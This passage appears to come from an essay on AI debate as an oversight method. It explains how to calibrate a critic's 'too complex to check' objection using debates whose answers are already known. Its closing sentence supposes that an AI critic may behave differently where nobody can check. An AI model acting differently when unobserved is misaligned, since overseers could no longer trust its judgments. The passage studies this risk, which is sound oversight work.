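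A developer can test whether a critic overuses this objection by looking at debates to which she already knows the right answers. If the critic calls 80% of the flawed arguments too complex to check, and 80% of the sound ones too, its objection is no evidence of a flaw, whatever its motive. If the figure for sound arguments is only 10%, the judge should take the objection seriously. Deborah Barnes and Bero used the same kind of count on 106 reviews of passive smoking and found a pattern that could not be seen in any single review. But the known cases will mostly be ones that somebody was able to check, and a critic may behave differently where nobody can.
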